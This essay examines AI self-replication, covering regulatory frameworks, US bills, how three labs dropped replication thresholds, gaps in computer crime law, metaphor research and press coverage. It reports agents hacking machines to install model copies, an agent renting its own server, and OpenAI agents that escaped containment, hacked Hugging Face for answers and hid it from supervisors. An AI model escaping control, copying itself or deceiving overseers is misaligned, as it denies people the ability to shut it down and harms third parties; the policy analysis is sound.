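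Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* criticizes the Act for not specifically addressing self-replication. That is true of its binding articles, but the recital and the code do address it. Neither sets a limit, so a company that finds that its model can replicate may still release it if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable.

In China, a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It warns that AI might one day acquire resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The framework is guidance, not law, and gives no test for any of these developments. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI went further in 2025 with a framework that sets red lines for intolerable risks and yellow lines for early warnings. When the laboratory tested leading models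 for self-replication that year, some reasoning models crossed the yellow line, but none crossed the red one. The yellow line is a sensible addition because it lets developers act before a model can replicate itself.

### Bills in the US Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the act would permanently ban AI that outperforms humans in most domains or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department sets rules.

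The bill also prohibits any system that displays one of six "superintelligence precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) names two of them, automating or greatly accelerating AI research and hacking into computers. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) adds helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Self-replication is not among these five, so it is at most one of the six. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, doesn't mention it either, and singles out subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. A prosecutor could try to argue that self-replication meets the bill's general definition of a precursor, a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, but copying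 a model does not make it more intelligent.

Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI already in use, since its sponsors themselves say existing models can hack computers and automate research. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. A ban on replication could also outlaw existing AI, depending on how replication is defined. The bill has little chance in the current Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

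A less prominent bill, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* (Office of Rep. Sherman), does name replication. It describes a federal programme to monitor AI systems for "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication" and the setting of their own goals, and to prevent these. The biological metaphor has shaped this list, which treats very different things alike. An inspector can establish whether a model has copied itself to another machine, but there is no accepted test for ambition. A House amendment from June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026) proposes "indicator properties" instead. One indicator of self-awareness is a system's capacity to maintain and use an internal model of itself over time. An OpenClaw agent that rereads a text file about its own personality might arguably meet this indicator.

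Other legislators have avoided the metaphor. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and that companies would have to report incidents. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* announced a third bill, which would monitor how well AI systems can do AI research on their own.

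Legislators' attention has moved towards self-improvement. The Beijing signatories put it in the same sentence as copying, but Casar is now more worried about self-improvement and wants a narrower bill against it in the next Congress. One reason for the concern is that self-improvement is already under way. *Reason* cites METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in the research.

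### How three companies dropped their thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each once had a threshold for self-replication, but all three removed or demoted it between October 2024 and April 2025.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, tied safeguards to a series of AI Safety Levels. A model would reach level 3, which required stronger security and stricter controls on use, if it completed half of a set of tasks testing for early signs of autonomous replication. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. It saw this ability as a step towards more dangerous ones, including replication. Reaching the checkpoint would trigger further tests and preparation, but not automatically stronger safeguards.

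According to Live in the Future, the third version of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, no longer included replication among its thresholds. Anthropic also gave up its binding commitment to stop development if its safety measures fell behind. It argued that the world might end up less safe if one careful company paused while others carried on. Anthropic still considers replication in its reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, where a model that steals its own weights and operates independently is one of several routes to disaster. However, these reports don't attach a fixed consequence to each route, as the policy does to each threshold.

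OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 gave its highest risk level to any model that could support itself and replicate in the wild with hardly any human direction. The company promised not to develop such a model further until it had reduced the risk. In April 2025 it moved replication to a list of "research categories", which have no thresholds. OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it judged that replication did not yet meet all these criteria. It kept thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It defined the replication category as harm that an agent could do by surviving, spreading and acquiring resources without using the abilities that OpenAI tracks in other categories.

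Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version replaced it with thresholds for models that can reason well enough, and secretly enough, to undermine human control. As a safeguard, DeepMind proposed monitoring what such models write and do. The new version kept thresholds for cyberattacks and for automating AI research. OpenAI also had both, but Anthropic's October 2024 policy listed cyberattacks for further investigation without setting a formal threshold.

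A reasonable argument for these changes is that most of the abilities an agent needs to replicate are dangerous whether or not it uses them to make copies. A company that tests for hacking will notice an agent that could break into a server, so it doesn't need to wait for the agent to install itself there. But the remaining thresholds don't cover an agent that earns money honestly and rents a server, since this takes no hacking, weapons or ability to improve itself. This is the first route in METR's threat model, and no threshold at OpenAI applies to it, even though the company's definition describes it almost exactly.

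#### Did the companies loosen the rules because models got better?

Live in the Future claims that "the guardrails came down in near-perfect lockstep" with growing capability, citing the rise in success rates in the Palisade tests in the year to May 2026. The dates do not fit this claim well. Anthropic demoted replication seven months before that year began, and OpenAI did so one month before. Only the third version of Anthropic's policy falls within the year. The AI Security Institute's tests show that models were also improving earlier, but none of this establishes why the companies acted. A company evades its own rule if it scraps a threshold because its next model would cross it, but one that scraps it long before then may have changed its mind about the risk.

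The critics have stronger evidence for their claim about the result. None of the three companies still had a threshold for self-replication by the time an agent could break into a machine and install a working model on it.

A hacking threshold can stand in for one on self-replication only if someone applies it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that the company had since dismantled the team that made such assessments.

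### What would a ban on copying catch?

Five imaginary agents show how the Beijing wording differs from the computer crime laws that governments wrote for people, viruses and worms.

| What the agent does | Under the Beijing statement | Under computer crime laws |
|---|---|---|
| Adds copies of itself to a cloud service, within its owner's limit | Allowed only if permission in advance is enough, and if setting up the service counts as assistance | No offence |
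| Starts more copies than its owner allowed, on the owner's account | Crosses the line | Probably no offence |
| Earns money, rents a server and installs itself there unasked | Crosses the line | No offence, unless it lied or stole to do so |
| Breaks into a server and installs itself there | Crosses the line | An offence by anyone who told it to; doubtful if nobody did |
| Breaks into a server and steals data, but makes no copies | Crosses only the separate line on cyberattacks, and only if the harm is serious | The same as for the agent that installs itself |

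The obvious difficulty for a ban is cloud scaling, in which software starts more copies of a program when demand rises and shuts them down when it falls, without a person approving each copy. An agent that divides a job among ten sub-agents does something similar, and the Beijing statement seems to cover this explicitly, since each sub-agent is a new AI system of similar ability. A ban that required human approval for every copy would outlaw much ordinary use of AI.

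A rule could avoid this by letting an owner approve copies in advance, within limits. If the owner permits up to 20 copies, on two named cloud accounts, for 24 hours, a twenty-first copy or any copy on another account would be a violation. The cloud company could enforce the limit without knowing anything about AI, and investigators could check afterwards whether it was kept. The rule would also cover the agents that Boxuan Zhang and colleagues tested, which had permission to make copies but made more than the job needed. Those extra copies would be a minor breach because the owner could switch them off, whereas even a single copy on a machine the owner does not control would be much more serious.

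A ban on self-replication would not cover an agent that does harm without copying itself. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. They tried to hide this, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Sanders cited the attack when he announced his bill. The attack is a good argument for rules on hacking and containment, but a ban on self-replication would have applied only if the agents had also copied themselves.

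#### Who would be guilty?

Existing law deals well with a person who deliberately releases a self-replicating agent. If Morris had told an agent to spread across the Internet instead of writing the worm himself, American prosecutors could still have argued that he intentionally accessed other people's computers, using the agent as his tool. California's contaminant law could also apply, because instructions to break in and copy itself are probably "designed" to alter or transmit information without permission, even though a general-purpose model is not.

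The law is much less suited to an agent that spreads without anyone intending it to. A program cannot be a defendant, so prosecutors need a person or company with the required state of mind. The 1994 federal offence of reckless transmission might have covered a developer who ignored an obvious danger, but Congress changed it in 1996. Recklessness about damage is now enough only if the defendant also intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. California requires that a person knowingly introduce the contaminant. In Britain, a person can be guilty of causing an unauthorised act as well as of doing it directly, but must know that the act is unauthorised. A developer whose agent unexpectedly breaks into another company's server could therefore escape conviction under all three laws, though the victim could still sue for negligence.

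The agent that pays for its own server exposes a different gap in the law. The hosting company allows it to use the machine, and if its weights are open, its developer allows it to copy them. Nobody has suffered damage. Viruses could not rent computers, so legislators in the 1990s had little reason to consider this case.

### Should replication itself be restricted?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want the strictest rule. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their main recommendation is that the reproduction of AI systems must stay under "absolute and complete" centralised human control, because they expect any weaker control to favour the systems best able to escape it.

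They also argue that a system need not be very intelligent to be dangerous, citing the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals far more complex than itself. This is a good objection to rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The Qwen model that spread through four countries in Palisade's demonstration has 27 billion parameters. If it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba's Qwen3 models were, its training took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is below the threshold of 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk and the Sanders bill would pause development. The bill's ban on systems that can hack might still apply to it.

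Absolute control is probably out of reach, though. Anybody who has downloaded an open-weight model can copy it, and no authority can recall the files. Governments could prohibit the release of new models, but this would seriously harm the researchers and businesses that depend on them, and copies of the old models would remain. The argument that control must be absolute is also weaker for agents that copy themselves exactly, because selection cannot favor copies that are harder to catch when all of them are equally easy to catch.

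A less absolute restriction, on copying to outside machines, is easier to defend. Investigators can detect such copying by finding the weights, the running process and the account that pays for them, whereas they might argue for years about whether an agent had sought power or deceived anyone. A rule based on effects applies only after somebody has suffered harm or an agent has broken into a system. By then, copies may be running in a dozen countries, with no single operator whom a court can order to stop them. Governments that distrust each other might also find a ban on such copies easier to verify than a promise to keep AI safe.

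Supporters of effect-based rules can answer that rules should aim to prevent harm, which agents can cause with or without copying themselves. Courts already apply the concepts of damage and unauthorised access. A rule about copying invites disputes over whether a persona file, a sub-agent or a different model counts as a copy, and a company could comply by having its agents recruit other agents instead. The rule might also lead developers to concentrate on testing for copying and fail to examine a more harmful ability.

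The law should rely mainly on the effect-based approach, because it covers both the Hugging Face attack and the agent that breaks in to install itself. Legislators would need to extend it to developers and operators who recklessly let an agent break in, since current offences largely do not cover them. The approach also does not cover the agent on the rented server. A narrow rule on replication could fill that gap by making it an offence to run an agent while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it may install itself on machines its operator cannot shut down. Cloud scaling and sub-agents would remain legal, and the rule would apply whether the agent copied its own weights or installed somebody else's. It would complement the AI Kill Switch Act, since a company's off switch is of little use against copies that run elsewhere.

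Criminals would ignore the rule, as they ignore the laws against malware. But the police could act against someone for releasing an agent on rented servers, even if it had not yet stolen from anyone. They would still have to find that person and the agent's copies.

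## How does the language of reproduction affect public debate?

Most voters will hear about self-replicating AI from headlines rather than from bills or research papers. People who read that AI "reproduces" may be more frightened, or want stricter laws, than people who read that a program installed itself on another computer. Psychologists have tested whether wording has a similar effect on views about crime.

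### Crime as a virus or a beast

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half the students read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and the other half that it was a "virus infecting" it. Both groups saw the same crime figures and then suggested what Addison should do. Of those who read about a beast, 74 per cent mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or prisons, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The rest mostly wanted to find the causes of crime or improve things like schools and the economy.

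In a second experiment, the two versions differed by only one word, and the gap was almost as large (71 against 54 per cent). Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most people cited the statistics instead. The word had an effect only when it described crime. When people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a version without either word, their answers did not differ.

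The metaphor seemed to affect which issue people wanted to investigate when it came in the first sentence, but not when it came in the last. If news works the same way, a striking headline may shape how people read the whole article, and a correction in the final paragraph may not undo that. But fewer than 200 people took part in each of these two experiments, and none of them was reading news about AI.

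*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) pointed out that the earlier experiments had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether "beast" raised support for enforcement or "virus" lowered it. Its own experiments added a version that simply called crime a "problem". They also had people choose among five policies, a format taken from a later study, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013). In four experiments, the largest with 1,026 people, the metaphor made no significant difference. In the two that asked people's opinions before and after reading, support for enforcement rose whichever word they had read. Part of that rise may have come from the questions, since the first was about the country's top ten cities and the second was about the city in the text.

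The reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, depended on how one of the five policies was classified. This policy combined neighbourhood watch schemes with community outreach. Earlier raters had rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but in 2014 a new group rated it 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore moved it from enforcement to reform and reanalysed the largest of the experiments by Steen's team.

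| Experiment | People | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 455 | 74 per cent | 56 per cent |
| The same study, one word changed | 246 | 71 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Steen and colleagues, largest experiment, original text | 350 | 52 per cent | 58 per cent |
| The same answers, with neighbourhood watch counted as reform | 350 | 26 per cent | 22 per cent |
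| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two policies only | 521 | 61 per cent | 53 per cent |

Reclassifying one policy reverses the direction of the result, which is a good reason not to rely on the reanalysis. The new ratings justify the change, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky made it after learning that the old classification showed no effect.

Their last experiment avoids the problem by offering only two answers, police patrols and education reform. They called the result statistically significant because 54.4 per cent of all answers matched the metaphor, which is more than half. Comparing the two groups directly gives weaker evidence, since a gap at least that wide would arise about 8 per cent of the time if the metaphor had no effect. In 2011 they had judged the metaphor's effect larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but in the 2015 experiment the parties differed by 22 percentage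 points and the two metaphor groups by fewer than eight. A single word probably sways a few people, but far fewer than the first experiments suggested.

### Experiments on descriptions of AI

In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues collected metaphors for AI from more than 12,000 Americans in 2023 and 2024. The metaphors included tools, assistants and thieves, and they became warmer and more humanlike over the period. The metaphors and the attitudes implicit in them accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. This doesn't show that the metaphors caused the differences in trust, because someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief.

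To separate cause from effect, researchers have to assign the descriptions themselves. In 2020, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues told people that a chatbot resembled, for example, a toddler or a trained professional. A hidden human wrote the chatbot's replies in every case. The descriptions affected opinions. People who expected less competence rated the chatbot more highly after using it, presumably because it exceeded their expectations.

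In another experiment from 2020, Ziv Epstein and colleagues told some readers that an AI system that had generated a picture was an artist's tool, and told others that it was an agent in its own right. The second group held the artist less responsible and the technologists more. This is good evidence that lifelike wording can change whom people hold responsible, but it does not support the common fear that such wording always makes people blame developers less.

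Nobody appears to have published an experiment on reproductive language, and the results on crime may not carry over, because crime is a virus only figuratively, while an AI agent that copies itself does replicate. Readers alarmed by a report that AI has "reproduced" may be reacting to the fact rather than the verb. To find out, researchers could give all participants the same account of a replication test and vary only whether the agent "installed a working copy", "copied itself" or "reproduced". They could then ask participants whether the agent wants to survive, who is to blame for any damage, and whether governments should ban such systems. With about 1,600 participants per version, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two versions.

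### From Palisade's paper to the news

Air and colleagues wrote some of the most dramatic lines about their study of AI self-replication themselves. Their May 2026 paper ends with "Autonomous self-replication is no longer hypothetical", and they warn of a growing population of agents "that no one owns". But they also state that they measured whether models can replicate, not whether they tend to, and that current systems may have no lasting motivation to do so. In the limitations section, they explain that each target machine had one simple flaw and no intrusion detection, and that the prompt named the machine to attack.

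Two days later, Min (2026) began the Euronews article *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* by reporting that scientists had "observed AI chatbots copying themselves". The word "chatbots" was an addition. Further down, Min correctly explained that the researchers had connected the models to custom software instead of using public chatbot apps, that the GPT and Claude models had installed Qwen, and that the targets were deliberately vulnerable. The full article informs readers well, but anyone who stopped after the first sentence might imagine ChatGPT spreading from one computer to another.

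Landymore's Futurism article, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, ran under the label "Be Fruitful and Multiply", God's blessing on living creatures in Genesis. Landymore explains that the researchers told the models to copy themselves, but names GPT-5.4 and Claude among the models tested and then reports that the successful models copied their weights, without mentioning that these two had installed Qwen. That omission is more serious than the biblical joke, because it could lead readers to think Claude had carried its own weights out of Anthropic's control. Landymore also mocks Anthropic's warnings about another model as "fearmongering-as-hype", so an alarming headline does not always mean that the writer is credulous.

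The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* kept the most qualifications. A caption under the researchers' prompt explains that the experiment tests the ability to self-replicate, not the propensity to do so. The article's most alarming number came from Palisade's public simulator, in which Claude Opus made 13,000 replicas in 12 hours. The Decoder also reported that the researchers called this an upper limit, because the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines.

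The simulator seems to treat every copy as being as capable as Opus, because its upper limit matches 16 rounds of 45 minutes in which every copy succeeds 81 per cent of the time (1.81^16 is about 13,000). In the experiment, the copies were Qwen, and the version that Opus installed had succeeded in only 19 per cent of its own attempts. If one Opus agent attacked once per round and each Qwen copy did the same at its lower success rate, there would be about 65 copies after 12 hours. The larger number would apply to an Opus that had obtained its own weights, which the experiment did not involve.

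Outside experts mostly objected to the biological metaphor, not the findings. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that Palisade had not found "a magical new form of machine life" but had automated a series of fairly standard intrusion steps. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, called the result "a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling". Watkins still considered the study a useful warning about where threats such as ransomware and stolen passwords are heading, though less urgent than those threats themselves, and Casanova-Mazet stressed the trend.

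The experts' comparison with a worm is apt, but Air and colleagues had not claimed that the models were alive or conscious. The experts were correcting an impression that the word "self-replicate" might give readers. This is a drawback of the word, because the correction took up part of an interview that could have covered the shortage of suitable GPU servers.

### Seven headlines for one blog post

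On 12 October 2026 Zhou and Freeman published their experiments with television boxes and imitation Android devices. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), they wrote that small models "may be months away" from being able to copy themselves across household devices. They were cautious there about both the timing and the result, and they limited the claim to small models. They were less careful in their own title, which referred simply to "AI models" and left out the delay.

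Several outlets published the story the next day. Reuters supplied a wire story that other outlets could reprint, and the Otago Daily Times ran the headline *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*. Euronews published English, Arabic and Greek versions under the same journalist's name. The English headline was *Anthropic warns AI models will soon self-replicate on their own* (2026). The Arabic headline, which begins *أنثروبيك تحذر* (2026), or "Anthropic warns", uses a verb for multiplying that Arabic speakers also apply to living things. The Greek headline, which begins *Anthropic* (2026), translates as "AI may soon self-reproduce beyond data centres".

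| Wording | How certain? | Which models? |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the post | "may be capable" | AI models |
| Text of the post | "may be months away" | Small AI models |
| Reuters | "may soon" | AI models |
| ABC News | "could soon" | AI models, "in small devices" |
| Nolan, in Fortune | "could soon" | Small AI models |
| Otago Daily Times | "may soon" | AI models |
| Euronews, English | "will soon" | AI models |
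| Euronews, Arabic | "will" | AI |
| Euronews, Greek | "may soon" | AI |

Five of these seven headlines kept some uncertainty, contrary to the usual complaint that journalists remove every "may", though the sample is not representative. The Euronews versions were of the same story, so the difference between them cannot come from different readings of the research and probably arose in the editing or translation.

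Headline writers dropped the word "small" more often. Only Fortune's headline used it for the models, while ABC News's applied it to the devices. The word is important because, as Nolan explains, the largest models need a data centre, where their developer can monitor them and shut them down. Without it, readers may picture the best-known AI systems escaping, when Zhou and Freeman were worried about much weaker ones that anyone can download. The researchers are partly to blame, since their own title also omitted the word.

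The articles also differed in what they reported about the tests. The summary of the Reuters story noted that Anthropic had simplified them and removed some security steps. ABC News quoted Anthropic's warning that such a replicator would be "challenging to shut down", but left out the finding that small models had failed to complete the whole process. Its article ended by calling this a developing story, which could suggest that something was already spreading. Under the subheading "Fear isn't evidence", Nolan included both the failure and Gregory Kurtzer's objections.

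Nolan's article was careful, but the picture above it showed a digital snake emerging from a laptop, with a caption about a possible "new and more dangerous era" of rogue AI. The snake suggests a predator that chooses its prey and strikes, whereas one of the experiments ran on a set of slow television boxes. ABC News used a photograph of Anthropic's logo, which is dull but identifies the company that ran the tests. Nobody has tested whether these pictures change what readers remember.

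### Mothers and tiger cubs

Some of the best-known biological language comes from leaders in AI. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton argued that people will not be able to keep more intelligent systems submissive and should give them "maternal instincts" instead. He said a baby's control over its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted he did not know how to build such instincts.

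Training AI to care about people as a mother cares about her baby is a sensible goal. A system that cared about people would be safer than one that obeyed them only until it found a way to disobey. The comparison is much weaker as an account of how people could control AI. A baby gets fed because its mother cares about it, but it cannot overrule her, replace her or switch her off. Mothers also make decisions for their children without asking, and favour their own children over other people's. Maternal care evolved, so developers would have to produce something similar through training and then check that it was genuine.

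Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told CNN that Hinton's framing was wrong and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun was more sympathetic, describing Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own idea, which is to build systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. LeCun compared those guardrails to the instincts of animals. Both men spoke of instincts, but under LeCun's plan people set the system's objectives and limits, while Hinton's relies on the goodwill of a system they can no longer control.

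In a CBS interview earlier in 2025, Hinton instead compared AI to a cute tiger cub that might want to kill its owner when it grows up. This comparison treats people as adults who chose to bring a dangerous animal home and can still give it up, whereas the mother comparison treats them as infants who had no say. The cub comparison better supports regulating companies now, because it places the decision and the blame with the owner. Hinton means the mother comparison to apply later, when he thinks control will have failed, but a listener who hears only that comparison might conclude that control has already failed.

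### A digital species

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed in a TED talk in April 2024 that people think of AI as "something like a new digital species". He argued that calling AI a tool no longer captured what it does, since it converses, remembers and acts on people's behalf. He also told the audience not to take the comparison too literally.

The word "species" suggests a population with its own ancestry and future, living alongside humans. Unlike a species, an AI product comes from a company, such as Microsoft, that makes and sells it. If a customer's AI agent empties a bank account by mistake, the customer needs to know who designed it, who set its permissions and who can stop it. Calling AI a species obscures those questions, much as the disease metaphor once left out the people who wrote viruses. It might also make companies seem less responsible to the public,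 but that is speculation, and in Epstein's experiment lifelike wording shifted responsibility towards the technologists.

A species may also have interests that deserve protection. People try to save endangered animals, and many think it wrong to kill even one animal without good reason. Someone who takes the comparison seriously could reasonably ask whether deleting a model harms it. Suleyman, however, argued in an August 2025 essay that companies should build AI "for people; not to be a person", and warned that systems which only seem conscious would lead users to campaign for AI rights. Calling AI a species is compatible with this position if the comparison is loose, but it makes the position harder to defend to the public.

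Calling an AI system a "species" or a "tool" doesn't settle whether it has interests, which depends on what the system is like. Reproduction is a poor guide to moral standing, however lifelike it makes a system sound. A mule can suffer even though it belongs to no species of its own and usually cannot reproduce, and nobody thinks it is cruel to delete a computer worm, which reproduces very well.

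### Melanie Mitchell's criticism

In "The metaphors of artificial intelligence", a November 2024 column in Science, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell contrasted people who treat large language models as individual minds with people who treat them as something closer to a library or a compressed copy of the Internet. She argued that the choice of metaphor affects how much people trust the systems, how scientists test them and how the law treats them. Researchers who think of a model as a mind may give it an exam designed for humans and assume that the score means what it would for a person. In copyright disputes, AI companies have compared training a model to a human learning from books, which makes unlicensed use of books sound more acceptable.

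These examples are stronger evidence than a general complaint about hype because each involves a decision that depends on the comparison. But they aren't experiments, so they can't show how much the metaphor affected the outcome. A company that wants to use books without paying would look for a helpful argument whatever metaphor was popular, and a judge can reject the comparison.

Comparing AI to a living thing can also make it sound less impressive. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, compares the models to writing and libraries rather than to living things. She calls them a "cultural technology" that gives people access to what others know.

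Gopnik's comparison with libraries works well for a model that answers questions, and it reminds readers that people wrote the training data. It fits AI agents less well because they can take actions that a library can't, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in 2026. A reader who thinks only of libraries may be as badly prepared for that incident as one who expects a new form of life.
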